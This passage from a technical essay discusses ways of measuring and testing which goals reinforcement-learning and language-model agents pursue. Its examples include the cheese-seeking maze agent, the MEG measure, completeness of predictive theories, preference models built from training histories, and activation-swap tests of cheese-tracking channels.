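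- Distance account: (900 + 80) / 1,000 = 98%
- "Always cheese": (900 + 70) / 1,000 = 97%

A score of 98% looks nearly complete, but the distance account gets one real choice in five wrong. Its lead of ten percentage points over "always cheese" has shrunk to one, and an account that got every choice wrong would still score 90%. If a share f of the situations is forced, then

overall agreement = f + (1 − f) × agreement at real choices

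so every difference between accounts shrinks by the factor 1 − f. The 70% is close to the real figure for the maze agent, which reached the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes that Mini and colleagues kept. Scoring only the real choices removes the dilution, but it also leaves a smaller sample. With 100 choices, a score of 80% has a standard error of four percentage points.

In a maze without loops, the cheese and corner accounts disagree only on the path that joins the cheese to the corner. From any other square, the first step towards one is also the first step towards the other. In the first 7 × 7 maze, 16 of the 31 free squares lie off that path. The two accounts agreed much more in training mazes. Grietzer and Turner note that the decision square almost always lay inside the 5 × 5 region at the top right, so the accounts agree on the whole walk to that region.

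Scoring each maze once, at the decision square D, avoids counting the same choice several times. A mouse that has turned right at D crosses five more squares before it reaches the cheese, and on each of them the corner account predicts that it will turn round. Scoring every step would therefore penalise the corner account six times for essentially one choice, and more often in mazes with longer branches.

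Grietzer and Turner also scored the mouse's first step at D when they edited mazes by hand, because counting how often it reaches the cheese penalises longer routes. If each step is correct with probability 0.98, the mouse completes six steps without an error 89% of the time, but thirty steps only 55% of the time.

Many environments have no obvious decision squares, so researchers need a general rule for finding the choices that matter. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) proposes picking states where the policy's action probabilities have low entropy, meaning that it strongly prefers a few actions. This works badly for comparing goals, because it would select a corridor where the mouse goes forward with probability 0.97 (entropy about 0.13) and leave out the decision square D (entropy 0.85). The paper also defines critical states as those where acting at random is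 much worse than acting optimally, but working out which actions are optimal requires assuming a goal first.

A rule from *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) suits the purpose better. It selects the states where an agent would act differently under different strategies z₁, …, z_k:

(1/k²) Σᵢ Σⱼ KL(π(· | s, zᵢ) ‖ π(· | s, zⱼ)) > t

where t is a threshold. Most of the states it found show the agents just before they commit to a strategy. One can put goal accounts in place of the strategies. In a corridor, where the cheese and corner accounts predict the same step, the left-hand side is zero. At D, with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05 for right and up under the cheese account and the reverse under the corner account, it is 1.23.

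Language model agents also seem to face many inconsequential choices. *CARL* (2025) studied an agent that answers questions by searching the web. It resampled the agent's action in a single state, let the agent continue deterministically, and measured how much the final reward varied. In more than half of the states the action made almost no difference, while in about 10% the standard deviation of the reward exceeded 0.4. An action can affect the reward without involving a choice between goals, so these figures don't measure the share of real choices in the sense used here. But they suggest that averaging agreement over all of an agent's steps would obscure how well the goal account and the policy agree on the steps that matter.

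### Scoring a utility function by its predictions

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, developed a behavioural relative of action agreement. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute a goal to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict it. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), takes a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome, and calculates how much better it predicts the policy than uniform guessing does:

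MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π [ Σ_t ( log π_β(a_t | s_t) − log (1/|A|) ) ]

Here π_β is a noisily optimal policy for U, |A| is the number of actions, and E_π is the average over the situations and actions that the real policy produces. MacDermott and colleagues choose π_β as the most random of all policies that achieve a given expected utility, so that they assume nothing about the agent except how well it does. In tasks with several steps, they therefore compute Q with a "soft" maximum over later actions instead of assuming those actions will be optimal.

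MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that sees cheese to its left or right and walks towards it with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The best β is log 2, which reproduces the 0.8 exactly. The average log-probability is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log ½ = −0.69 for uniform guessing, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always walks towards the cheese gets the maximum score of 0.69, and so does one that always walks away from it, because β may be negative. They point out that one could put a minus sign on the score in the second case.

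MEG is a sum over steps, so forced moves don't dilute it as they would an average. But every competent step along a corridor counts as evidence for both the cheese and the corner, so a high MEG for the cheese doesn't show that a mouse prefers it to the corner. The difference between the cheese and corner scores is more useful, because steps that both utility functions predict equally well cancel out.

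MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4 × 10 grid with a cliff along the top row and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards it. For optimal policies, MEG was 37.8 when the goal was a single square, 16.8 when it covered three squares and 18.9 when it covered four. More policies do well when the goal is easy, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. When they used a neural network to search for the best-fitting utility function, MEG stayed between 32 and 35, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal described its behaviour better.

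The measure also depends strongly on its theory of competence. A policy that acted at random 10% of the time and optimally otherwise scored only 2.4 on the environment's own reward, but 26.1 on the best utility function that the network found. This is probably because, under noisy optimality, serious mistakes should be rarer than minor ones, whereas this policy's random actions were just as common beside the cliff as elsewhere.

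MacDermott and colleagues list other limits. Any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so the result depends on which variables the utility function may use. Computing MEG requires running various policies in the environment, which may be infeasible if the environment is large. The score also covers only the situations the policy encounters, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a difference in one early action leads them to different situations. The researchers hope to apply MEG to utility functions that take a network's hidden states as input, which would make it a test of goal features as well as behaviour.

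Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that such measures confuse having a goal with being able to reach it. In a maze without cheese, a mouse looking for cheese behaves no differently from one wandering at random. MEG gives every policy a score of zero there, which seems reasonable if one reads the score as evidence about the goal, because such a maze provides none. Their objection about granularity is harder to answer, because "this piece of cheese", "any cheese" and "food" all predict the same steps in a maze with one piece of cheese, and only a changed environment can separate them. They also show that the calculation quickly becomes intractable when two mice respond to each other. They conclude that goal-directedness only indicates how well a formal model fits a system, which is enough for using action agreement to show that one account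 fits better than another.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues, 2025) measures goal-directedness separately from ability. It tests the skills a task requires, such as measuring the height of a block, and estimates how well the agent could do if it used those skills fully. Random performance counts as 0 and full use of the agent's skills as 1. If acting at random earns 10 points, the agent's skills would allow 60, and it earns 50, then it scores 0.8, even if a more skilled agent could earn 100.

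### A language model with a blurred map

An agent with the right goal can also take wrong steps because it misrepresents its surroundings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, by Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), tests this by comparing a language model's moves with a map decoded from its activations. The model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, received each maze as a grid of text symbols, with an instruction to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. It reasoned briefly and then chose one move at a time. Arghal and colleagues gave the model its goal in the prompt and did not train it on the task by reinforcement learning. The trained maze agent acquired its goals through training, so the two may not represent goals in the same way.

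The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open spaces to mazes without loops. A move counted as correct if it lay on any shortest path. Accuracy fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open grids to 66.6% in the densest mazes. Part of the drop in mazes may come from the measure itself, because two of the four moves are often optimal on an open grid, while only one is in a maze without loops. Rotating, reflecting or transposing the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

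They then added a key that opened nothing. The agent collected it in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. Accuracy was still 97.2%, so only about one move in fifty was a mistake towards the key. Mistakes this rare would barely affect an overall score. Some wrong moves would approach the key by chance, so the 75% somewhat overstates the key's influence.

Another experiment gave the agent two equally short routes to the goal, one of which contained a useless key. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key present and 75.5% without it. Because both routes are optimal, agreement with "take a shortest path to the goal" is the same whichever the agent chooses, so the score can't detect a preference for keys.

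Arghal and colleagues recorded activations just before and just after the model's reasoning, then trained probes to predict what was in each square from the activations and the square's coordinates. A small neural network probe was correct for about 70% of squares, and for 75.7% on 11 × 11 grids, where a linear probe was correct for only 39.1%. The neural network probe often labelled several neighbouring squares as the agent or the goal, and it missed many walls, but its best guesses for the agent's and goal's positions were on average less than two steps off.

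After the model had reasoned, the probe's accuracy at decoding the map fell from 75% to 60%. A separate probe for the model's plan predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time after reasoning, up from 41.5% before. Plans were decodable only a short way ahead. The first five moves were all correct in at most 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

Arghal and colleagues then computed the shortest path on the decoded map and checked whether the agent's moves followed it. On average, 82.5% did, compared with about 87% for the true map. Of the moves that were suboptimal on the true map, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded one. The researchers take this to mean that in many of its failures, the agent was still pursuing the goal but had an inaccurate picture of the grid.

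That figure leaves out the moves that fit only the true map. Combining the rates they report gives this approximate breakdown:

| Out of 100 moves | 7 × 7 grids | 15 × 15 grids |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal on both maps | 89 | 66 |
| Optimal on the true map only | 9 | 13 |
| Optimal on the decoded map only | 1 | 13 |
| Optimal on neither | 1 | 8 |

Only the two middle rows help to decide which map describes the agent better. The true map does clearly better on small grids, and the two maps do equally well on the largest. So the decoded map accounts for many of the agent's mistakes, but it also gets wrong at least as many moves that the true map gets right. Some of the mistakes it accounts for may be chance matches, because on fairly open grids a map with the goal slightly out of place still makes about two of the four moves optimal. The decoded map accounted for up to 88.4% of mistakes on those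 grids, compared with 37.4% in the densest mazes.

The comparison may understate how well the agent's own map explains its moves, because it reduces a blurred map to one position for the agent and one for the goal. When Arghal and colleagues allowed three, five or ten candidate positions, the agent's moves fitted the decoded maps better than the true one. They suggest that the agent plans with several possible positions in mind. However, allowing more candidates also makes more moves count as optimal, which raises the score whatever the agent does. Log-likelihood would be a stricter test, because an account that allows several moves has to divide its probability among them.

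The researchers also replaced activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing them at a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, even at the positions where the probes had found the map. This was true even of the layer whose map matched more than four in five of the model's moves. Replacing the activations at all layers together did change the move.

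## Predicting choices in situations not used to build the account

A goal account can agree with the policy just because someone adjusted it until it did. Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese in half of 100 mazes, and a researcher tries 20 rules for predicting its choice, none of them related to how it chooses. Each rule will be right in about 50 mazes, give or take 5, but the best of the 20 will on average be right in about 59. In 100 new mazes, that rule will be right in about 50. A list of what the mouse did in each maze is the extreme case, because it scores 100% on those mazes and makes no predictions about others.

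Held-out prediction avoids this by fixing the account first and then scoring it on situations that played no part in building it. What a good score shows depends on how the new situations differ from the old ones:

| What is new in the test | What a good score shows |
|---|---|
| Another run in the same maze | The account doesn't just fit the luck of one run |
| Mazes from the same generator | It captures a regularity that holds across mazes |
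| Goal positions outside the range used before | It doesn't depend on where the goal usually was |
| Pairs of objects not yet compared | The agent's preferences are consistent with each other |
| Agents with other training histories | It captures how training produces preferences |

An account can pass one of these tests and fail another. The label "the way to the cheese" for channel 73, for example, would have passed a test in new mazes but not one with the cheese in new positions. Randomly splitting the training mazes wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the cheese would have been in the same region in both halves.

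### Three distances that predict the choice

Mini and colleagues tested how well properties of the maze predict whether the mouse reaches the cheese. They used the 5,239 runs described earlier, one per maze. All these mazes have a decision square, so forced moves don't inflate the scores. Ten times over, they fitted a logistic regression to a random 80% of the mazes and scored it on the other 20%, about 1,050 mazes. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of features into a probability:

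P(cheese) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃)))

where the x's are the features and the b's are weights fitted to the data. A penalty on the total size of the weights pushes those of unhelpful features towards zero.

They began with 11 candidate features, mostly straight-line distances and path lengths between landmarks such as the cheese, the decision square and the top-right square. Six of these predicted the outcome better on their own than always guessing "cheese", which is right 71.4% of the time. The best single feature, the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right 5 × 5 region, reached 77.5%. The main version of the regression uses three features:

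| Feature | Weight | Accuracy if left out |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Path length from the decision square to the cheese | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese | −0.516 | 81.7% |

Together, the three distances correctly predicted whether the mouse reached the cheese in 82.4% of held-out mazes. All three weights are negative, so the mouse is less likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances is large. In the first 7 × 7 maze above, the distances are 6, 6 and 4.5. In the second, where the cheese lies just below D, they are 6.3, 4 and 2.8. The shorter distances from D make the mouse more likely to reach the cheese in the second maze, while the longer distance to the corner makes it slightly less likely.

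Using all six features that work on their own raises the accuracy to 84.1%, but the weights become hard to interpret because the features overlap. Mini and colleagues measured the overlap with the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of a feature's variance that the other features account for. Researchers usually treat values above 4 as a warning. All six features exceeded 5, and the two straight-line distances from the cheese to the top right reached about 108, so the other five features account for 99% of the variance of each. With so much overlap, a regression can give one feature a large positive weight and offset it with a negative weight on another. For example, the path length from the cheese to the top-right square has a negative weight on its own but a weight of +1.142 in the six-feature version.

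Mini and colleagues kept the three features whose weights, they report, never changed sign across 2,000 random splits of the data or 200 random subsets of the six features. They also found that their conclusions held in another set of 10,000 mazes. Choosing features using the same data from which the test mazes are later drawn can inflate the score, but the effect should be tiny because only three weights are fitted.

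### Does it matter how near the cheese looks?

The choices of an agent that maximises discounted reward should depend on how far it has to walk to the cheese, not on the straight-line distance. The most surprising result of the regression is therefore the negative weight on straight-line distance after controlling for path length. Mini and colleagues take this to mean that seeing the cheese nearby activates the agent's pursuit of it.

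The evidence for the effect of straight-line distance is weaker than for the other two features. Leaving it out lowers the accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, or about 37 mazes in 5,239. Its printed weight is also +0.523 in the six-feature version but −0.516 in the three-feature version, which conflicts with the claim that its sign never changed. One of these may be a misprint. But an earlier regression in the blog post by Mini and colleagues also gave it a negative weight. That regression used four features and was right in 83.3% of 2,000 held-out mazes, compared with 69.1% for always guessing "cheese". Its fourth feature, the distance from the decision square to the corner, had a positive weight that the team couldn't explain.

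Mini and colleagues repeated the three-feature regression on thirteen of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained, with about 550 mazes for each. Path length and the distance from the cheese to the corner had negative weights in all thirteen. Straight-line distance from the decision square had a negative weight in nine, zero in three and a positive weight in one. The effect was strongest in the *n* = 5 network, which they had chosen to study.

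Even a reliable weight on straight-line distance could reflect something else correlated with it. If two paths are equally long, the one whose ends are closer together has more bends, and the bends themselves might affect the mouse. Pairs of mazes that differ in only one respect would help separate these effects. Mini and colleagues show such a pair for path length, where a longer walk makes the mouse far less likely to go for the cheese although the straight-line distances stay the same.

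Anyone with a map of the maze could measure these features without looking at the network, and the regression would work just as well if a person controlled the mouse. So the 82.4% doesn't show that any activation explains the mouse's choices. It does give a baseline for internal features. If a readout of the eleven cheese-tracking channels predicted 80% of the choices, it would do worse than three measurements from the map.

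### Completeness: how much of the possible improvement

An accuracy of 82.4% is hard to judge without knowing how well one could do. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, point out that 55% would be striking for predicting whether a share price will rise and extremely weak for predicting the movement of the Earth. They propose measuring a theory's completeness, its improvement on a naive baseline as a share of the largest improvement possible:

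completeness = (score − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

They state it in terms of prediction errors, which comes to the same thing. For the three distances, with a ceiling of 100%, completeness is (82.4 − 71.4) / (100 − 71.4) = 11.0 / 28.6, or about 38%. But the mouse's partly random choices put the noise ceiling below 100%. If it were, say, 90%, completeness would be 11.0 / 18.6, or about 59%. The choice of baseline matters just as much:

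| Features | Baseline | Completeness, ceiling 100% | Completeness, ceiling 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three distances | Always "cheese" (71.4%) | 38% | 59% |
| Six distances | Always "cheese" (71.4%) | 44% | 68% |
| Three distances | Coin toss (50%) | 65% | 81% |

The same regression can therefore be called 38% or 81% complete, so a figure means little without its baseline and ceiling. Always guessing "cheese" is the fairer baseline, because anyone can notice that the agent usually reaches the cheese without understanding the agent.

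Fudenberg and colleagues applied the measure to human behaviour. One of their datasets records the sure payment that people considered as good as a given lottery. Cumulative prospect theory, a standard model of such choices, had a mean squared error of 67.38, compared with 103.81 for the naive baseline. Although that error is still large, the best attainable error was about 65.58, so the theory was 95% complete. In another dataset, people made up sequences of eight coin tosses, and the theories predicted the last toss from the first seven. The better of two theories lowered the error from 0.25 to 0.2492, which is 0.3% of the way to perfect prediction but 14% of the way to the best attainable error, 0.2441.

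Completeness also depends on which situations are in the data. A model of how people play unfamiliar games was 68% complete on one set of games but 97% complete on a set where one action was clearly better than the others by the model's own standard. Adding mazes where the cheese is obviously close could similarly raise the maze regression's score, even if the agent and the account stayed the same.

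A model can also score highly because it is flexible. Fudenberg and colleagues couldn't tell whether prospect theory did well because it describes people correctly or because it could have fitted almost any pattern of answers. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore pairs completeness with restrictiveness. *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes restrictiveness as a measure of how badly a model fits synthetic datasets drawn from a set of patterns chosen in advance. Testing on new mazes doesn't remove this concern. A large neural network trained on pictures of mazes might do equally well at predicting the held-out choices of a mouse with quite different goals. A regression with three weights could not do that for many kinds of mouse, so its success is more informative.

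*Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) distinguishes two ways of scoring a theory with adjustable parameters. Fitted completeness uses the parameter values that fit best, whereas probabilistic completeness takes account of the whole range of predictions the theory allows. Suppose that, on one account, the mouse goes for the cheese if it is within k steps, where k is equally likely to be 2, 8 or 14, and that these versions are right in 45%, 82% and 73% of mazes. Fitted completeness uses the 82% and comes to 37%, with a ceiling of 100%. The average accuracy is only 67%, which is worse than always guessing "cheese", so the account predicts well only after k has been fitted to the data.

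### Finding the noise ceiling

Mini and colleagues ran the mouse once per maze, which isn't enough to show where the ceiling lies. If pᵢ is the probability that the mouse reaches the cheese in maze i, the best possible prediction is the more likely outcome, so

ceiling = (1/N) Σᵢ max(pᵢ, 1 − pᵢ)

One can estimate the ceiling on prediction accuracy by running the mouse many times in each maze. Using the observed frequencies directly gives too high a figure. If the mouse reaches the cheese exactly half the time, no prediction can be right more than 50% of the time, but in ten runs the more common outcome will on average make up 62%. A safer method uses half of the runs to pick the more common outcome and the other half to score that pick. This gives a slightly low figure, because the more common outcome in a few runs is sometimes not the more likely one. Apart from sampling error, the true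 ceiling lies between the two estimates.

Even two runs per maze would put useful limits on the ceiling. The two runs in maze i end the same way with probability pᵢ² + (1 − pᵢ)². If they agreed in 82% of mazes, the ceiling would be between 82% and 90%. It would be 90% if the mouse were equally unpredictable in every maze, and 82% if its choice in each maze were either certain or a coin toss.

The maze agent's action probabilities on every free square are enough to calculate the exact probability that it reaches the cheese, so there is no need to simulate runs.

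This ceiling applies to a predictor given all the information about the maze. A predictor given only three distances has a lower ceiling, because two mazes can have the same distances but lead to different choices. Fudenberg and colleagues estimate this kind of ceiling with a lookup table, which groups situations with the same features and predicts the typical outcome in each group. In the coin-toss data, a table that used only the number of heads among the first seven tosses achieved 59% of the possible improvement, and one that used only tosses four to seven achieved 36%. A similar table for the mazes, with distances rounded so that each group contains enough mazes, would show whether to look for a better formula or for other features.

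### New pairs of objects

In the maze regression, the alternatives were always the cheese and the corner, whereas Brown and Young varied them. Their main analysis covers 108 agents, 12 trained on one goal object and 96 on two in succession. The training goals were combinations of three colours and four shapes. For the tests, they added a colour and two shapes that no agent had been rewarded for reaching, which gave 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They ran each agent 100 times with each pair, in randomly generated mazes, and recorded which object it reached first, if any.

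They then gave each object a score V for each agent, such that

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V_A − V_B)))

This is a strong restriction. If an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the score differences are both 1, so it must choose A over C 88% of the time. An agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A could not have such scores.

The accuracy of about 90% on held-out pairs mentioned earlier comes from these scores. The exact figure is 89.7%. It excludes pairs where the agent's two rates differed by less than ten points and includes the agents that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in view, nearly 300 in all. The predicted probabilities were off by about nine percentage points on average.

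Each object appears in 23 pairs, and about 17 of these (three quarters) were available for fitting its score. The test therefore shows that an agent's choices are consistent with each other, although its training didn't require them to be. It doesn't show that one could predict how the agent will treat an untested object or what another agent will prefer.

### New training histories

Brown and Young addressed that harder problem with latent policy gradients, a method that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. It gives each agent ten hidden numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes, and simulates how training would change them. The simulation's rules contain 57 parameters, which Brown and Young fitted to the whole set of agents, with none specific to a single agent.

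In the simulation, training on a goal g raises its value until it reaches a fixed level, 1/τ. Other objects gain value according to their similarity to g. If training runs to completion without a second object in view, the new value of an object x is

V_new(x) = V_old(x) + [1/τ − V_old(g)] · k(x, g) / k(g, g)

where k measures similarity, as fitted to the agents' behaviour. Shapes count for more than colours in k, and the cross counts most of all.

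In a worked example using Brown and Young's published values, training an untrained agent to reach a red cross raises its value for the red cross from −1.38 to 1.43, an increase of 2.82. The similarity ratio is 0.63 for a blue cross and 0.25 for a red ring, so their values rise from −1.19 to 0.57 and from −2.03 to −1.34. Reaching neither object always has value 0. Dividing the exponential of each value by the sum of the exponentials gives probabilities of 58% for the blue cross, 9% for the red ring and 33% for neither. The agent should therefore choose the object with the trained shape much more often than the one with the trained colour, although it has never had to choose between them.

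A second stage of training applies the same formula to the values left by the first. Early goals can therefore persist, and a goal that already has a high value when the second stage begins changes the agent less.

Brown and Young scored the predictions by their KL divergence from the observed frequencies, so lower is better. For training histories not used in the fit, the average was 0.153, compared with 0.368 for predicting all three outcomes as equally likely. How complete this makes the method depends on what one takes as the best attainable score:

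| Best attainable KL divergence | What it assumes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | An object's value is the sum of a value for its colour and one for its shape | 88% |
| 0.092 | Every object has a single value for each agent | 78% |
| About 0.01 | None: the exact probabilities are known | 60% |

The first two figures come from Brown and Young, who fitted values directly to each agent's observed choices. The third is an estimate of the sampling error in 100 runs with three outcomes. The 60% figure is closest to completeness in the sense used above, because the other two leave out whatever the simple preference models miss.

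In a stricter test, the method was fitted only to agents with one stage of training and then used to predict the preferences of agents with two. The average divergence was 0.185, about half the 0.378 from predicting equal probabilities. A version that considered only the last training goal did much worse, at 0.264. A version that ignored the order of the two stages had a divergence of 0.202, which suggests order matters less than which goals an agent trained on.

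The method also predicts which object an agent prefers less well than one of its headline figures suggests. When fitted to all the data, it predicted the favoured object correctly in 87.7% of cases by one count and 79.0% by another. The second count leaves out runs in which the agent reached neither object and rescales the rest. Rescaling can't change which object is ahead, so the gap must come from the rule that excludes near-ties. If an agent reaches one object in 6% of runs and the other in 2%, the result counts as a near-tie before rescaling, but becomes a preference of 75% to 25% afterwards. The method is evidently less accurate for such weak attractions. Brown and Young also trained only one agent per history, so the data can't show how much two agents with the same history would differ.

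### What inner states add to the observation

The successful predictions so far were all made without looking inside the network. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested whether looking inside improves prediction. They trained four kinds of agent on Sokoban, then trained a separate neural network to predict each agent's next five actions. This predictor received the current board and action, with or without the agent's inner state. It learned from up to 50,000 steps of play, and a prediction counted as correct only if all five actions were right.

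The agents differed in what their inner states contained. MuZero, which searches ahead in a learned model of the game, produces explicit plans, and the predictor received the line of play that the search had visited most. This raised its accuracy from 40% to 87%, which would correspond to a rise from 83% to 97% per action if errors at each step were independent. If every action is predictable in principle, the plan supplied 47 of the 60 percentage points between the baseline and perfect accuracy, a completeness of 78%. Thinker, an agent that learns how to search, showed a similar gain.

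Activations improved the predictions only moderately for the DRC agent, which has memory but no explicit model of the game, and for an agent trained with an algorithm called IMPALA. The IMPALA agent is a convolutional network without memory that, like the maze agent, chooses its action directly from the current image. Chung and colleagues suggest that the activations may have helped because they contain plans, or only because they present the board in a form that is easier to learn from.

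The agent without memory computes its activations from the board alone, so they can't contain any information that isn't in the board. Chung and colleagues had the agents always take their most probable action, and moves in Sokoban have fixed results, so the board completely determines this agent's next five actions. Any gain from the activations therefore shows that they reduce the computation or training data the predictor needs. The DRC agent's memory can hold information about earlier steps, such as a route it has already settled on, so a gain for that agent could also reflect this extra information. The later work on Sokoban described above supports the first explanation for DRC agents, since it found routes in their activations and changed the agents' behaviour by editing them.

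Chung and colleagues also coloured a random empty square blue and predicted whether the agent would step on it within five moves. MuZero's and Thinker's plans helped predict this, but the activations of the other two agents did not. The colour had no effect on the reward, so these two agents may not have represented it. An inner state that helps predict an agent's actions can still be of little use for predicting something that matters only to the observer.

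Chung and colleagues also tested a method that needed no goal features. They trained a model of the game alongside the DRC and IMPALA agents, ran each agent in it for five steps, and gave the result to the predictor. With an accurate model, this worked even better than using MuZero's or Thinker's plans. They then made the model less reliable by shrinking it, by replacing a quarter of the agent's actions with doing nothing, and by showing the agent up to one square from its true position. These changes generally reduced the accuracy of action predictions more when the predictor used simulations than when it used plans, but the results for the blue square were mixed.

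Simulation predicts the agent's choices well because it runs the policy itself, so its accuracy is not evidence of what the agent is pursuing. It is more useful for estimating the highest accuracy a goal account could reach.

A comparable experiment on the maze agent would train three predictors on the same number of mazes. The first would receive only the three distances. The second would also receive the eleven channels, recorded with the mouse on the decision square, and the third would receive the distances and the picture of the maze. If adding the channels and adding the picture each raised held-out accuracy from 82% to 87%, the channels would have offered no advantage over the picture. If the channels raised it to 87% but the picture only to 84%, the channels would have made information about the choice easier for a predictor to use. The latter result could occur even if the policy's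 later layers ignored the channels.

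## Swapping activations to test what a goal feature carries

Testing whether the policy uses the eleven cheese-tracking channels requires changing their activations and seeing whether the agent's actions change. Mini and colleagues did this by replacing the channels' activations with activations from other mazes.

### One swap, step by step

Let the first 7 × 7 maze above be the target, with the mouse on the decision square D and the cheese at the bottom right. The donor maze below has different walls, but its cheese is in the same place:

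```
. . . # . . T
. # # # . # #
. # . . . # .
. # # # . # .
. . . . . . .
# # . # # # .
S . . # . . C
```

The swap then goes as follows:

1. Run the network on the donor maze and store the activations of the eleven channels.
2. Run it on the target maze, up to the layer that contains the channels.
3. Overwrite the eleven channels with the stored values and leave the other 117 channels as they are.
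4. Run the remaining layers and compare the action probabilities with the usual ones.

If the eleven channels carry only the cheese's position, the stored values contain nothing new, and the policy should still go right with probability 0.55 and up with probability 0.40. Now suppose the donor's cheese is in the top-left corner instead. In the target maze, the path from D to that corner starts with a step left. If the policy gets the cheese's position only from these channels, the mouse should go left towards the imaginary cheese or up towards the top-right corner, but hardly ever right.

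The logic comes from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues published in 2022. It is a method for testing claims about how a network works internally. A researcher first writes the claim as a diagram showing which parts of the network compute which quantities. The diagram implies which swaps should make no difference. An activation that represents some quantity can be replaced with its value from any input on which that quantity is the same, and an activation that doesn't matter can be replaced with its value from any input. The method makes as many of these swaps as it can at once, choosing the inputs at random, and measures how much of the network's performance remains. The Redwood team tried it on a small network that judges whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. Two partial versions of their explanation preserved 88% and 84% of the performance,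 and the full, more specific version preserved 72%.

In Mini and colleagues' diagram, the eleven channels depend only on the cheese's position, and the other 117 may depend on anything in the image, including the cheese's position. Swaps from mazes with the cheese in the same place test the diagram directly, while swaps from mazes with the cheese elsewhere test whether the policy uses the position carried by the eleven channels at all.

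### Borrowed values instead of zeros

Redwood Research advise against the simpler methods of setting the channels to zero or to their average value, because both can put the network in a state it never reaches by itself, with unpredictable effects on performance. Channel 55, for example, is normally negative away from the cheese, so a grid of zeros is not how it represents a maze without cheese. If the mouse then behaved differently, the cause could be the missing information or just the unfamiliar pattern. Values taken from another maze are of a kind the later layers normally receive, so the swap breaks only their connection with the current maze.

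Resampling can't separate two properties that always occur together. Smaller mazes fill only part of the 25 × 25 game grid, so only a large maze can have cheese near the edge. Donors with cheese in the same place as the target therefore tend to be similar in size too. If the channels also carried information about size, swapping activations between two such mazes would only partly reveal it.

### What the swaps did at the decision square

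Over 200 mazes, Mini and colleagues counted how often a swap changed the policy's most probable action at the decision square. The action changed in 40% of cases when the donor's cheese was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. If each figure is based on 200 swaps, the standard errors are about 3.5 and 2.2 percentage points, so the difference is far too large to be due to chance. The policy uses the channels, mostly for the position of the cheese.

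The second figure should have been zero if the channels carried nothing but the cheese's position. Mini and colleagues conclude that the channels also weakly affect behaviour through something else. Two details of the method may have raised the figure. First, it counts only changes in the most probable action, so a tiny shift counts fully when two actions are almost tied. For example, a policy that goes right with probability 0.48 and up with probability 0.47 will switch after a shift of less than 0.01. Second, the blog post describes running the network once on the donor maze and using the stored values for every position of the mouse in the target maze. The mouse was therefore often in a different place in the two mazes, which would matter if the channels respond to the mouse's position.

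In the paper's examples, when the donor's cheese was near the top-right training region, the mouse went to the corresponding place in the target maze after the swap. When the donor's cheese was at the bottom right, the mouse usually headed for the top-right corner. This fits the earlier regression, in which cheese far from the corner attracts the mouse less. But the mouse would also go to the corner if the swap had only erased the mark at the cheese's true position, so a changed action doesn't by itself show that the false mark attracted the mouse.

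### An average over every square

A second experiment gives a less clear picture. In each of 30 mazes, Mini and colleagues placed the mouse on every free square in turn and measured the total variation distance between the action probabilities before and after a swap. They then repeated this with eleven channels picked at random from the rest. The average changes were:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
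|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, the cheese's position matters for the cheese-tracking channels and apparently not for the random ones. But the difference between 0.88% and 1.26% is small. Worse, replacing the cheese-tracking channels changed the policy more than replacing random channels did, even when the cheese was in the same place. Under the strict claim, the policy should not have changed in that case.

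Mini and colleagues say these results are somewhat weaker than they would expect if their diagram were entirely accurate. They think the bias towards influential channels described earlier may be part of the reason. Dividing each random-place figure by the same-place figure in its row roughly corrects for this bias. The ratio is 1.4 for the cheese-tracking channels and 0.9 for the random ones. Among single channels, it is 1.7 for channel 55 (0.31% against 0.18%) and 1.0 for channel 52.

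They also caution that the average can't distinguish many tiny changes from a few large ones. It includes all the forced moves, so even a complete reversal at the decision square changes it very little. Suppose a swap exchanges the two main probabilities at D, so that the mouse goes up with probability 0.55 and right with probability 0.40. The total variation distance at D is 0.15. Averaged over the 31 free squares of the 7 × 7 maze, that is 0.48%, which is more than the difference of 0.38 points between the two kinds of swap. A maze built the same way to fill the 25 × 25 grid would have 337 free squares, and the same reversal would add only 0.04%.

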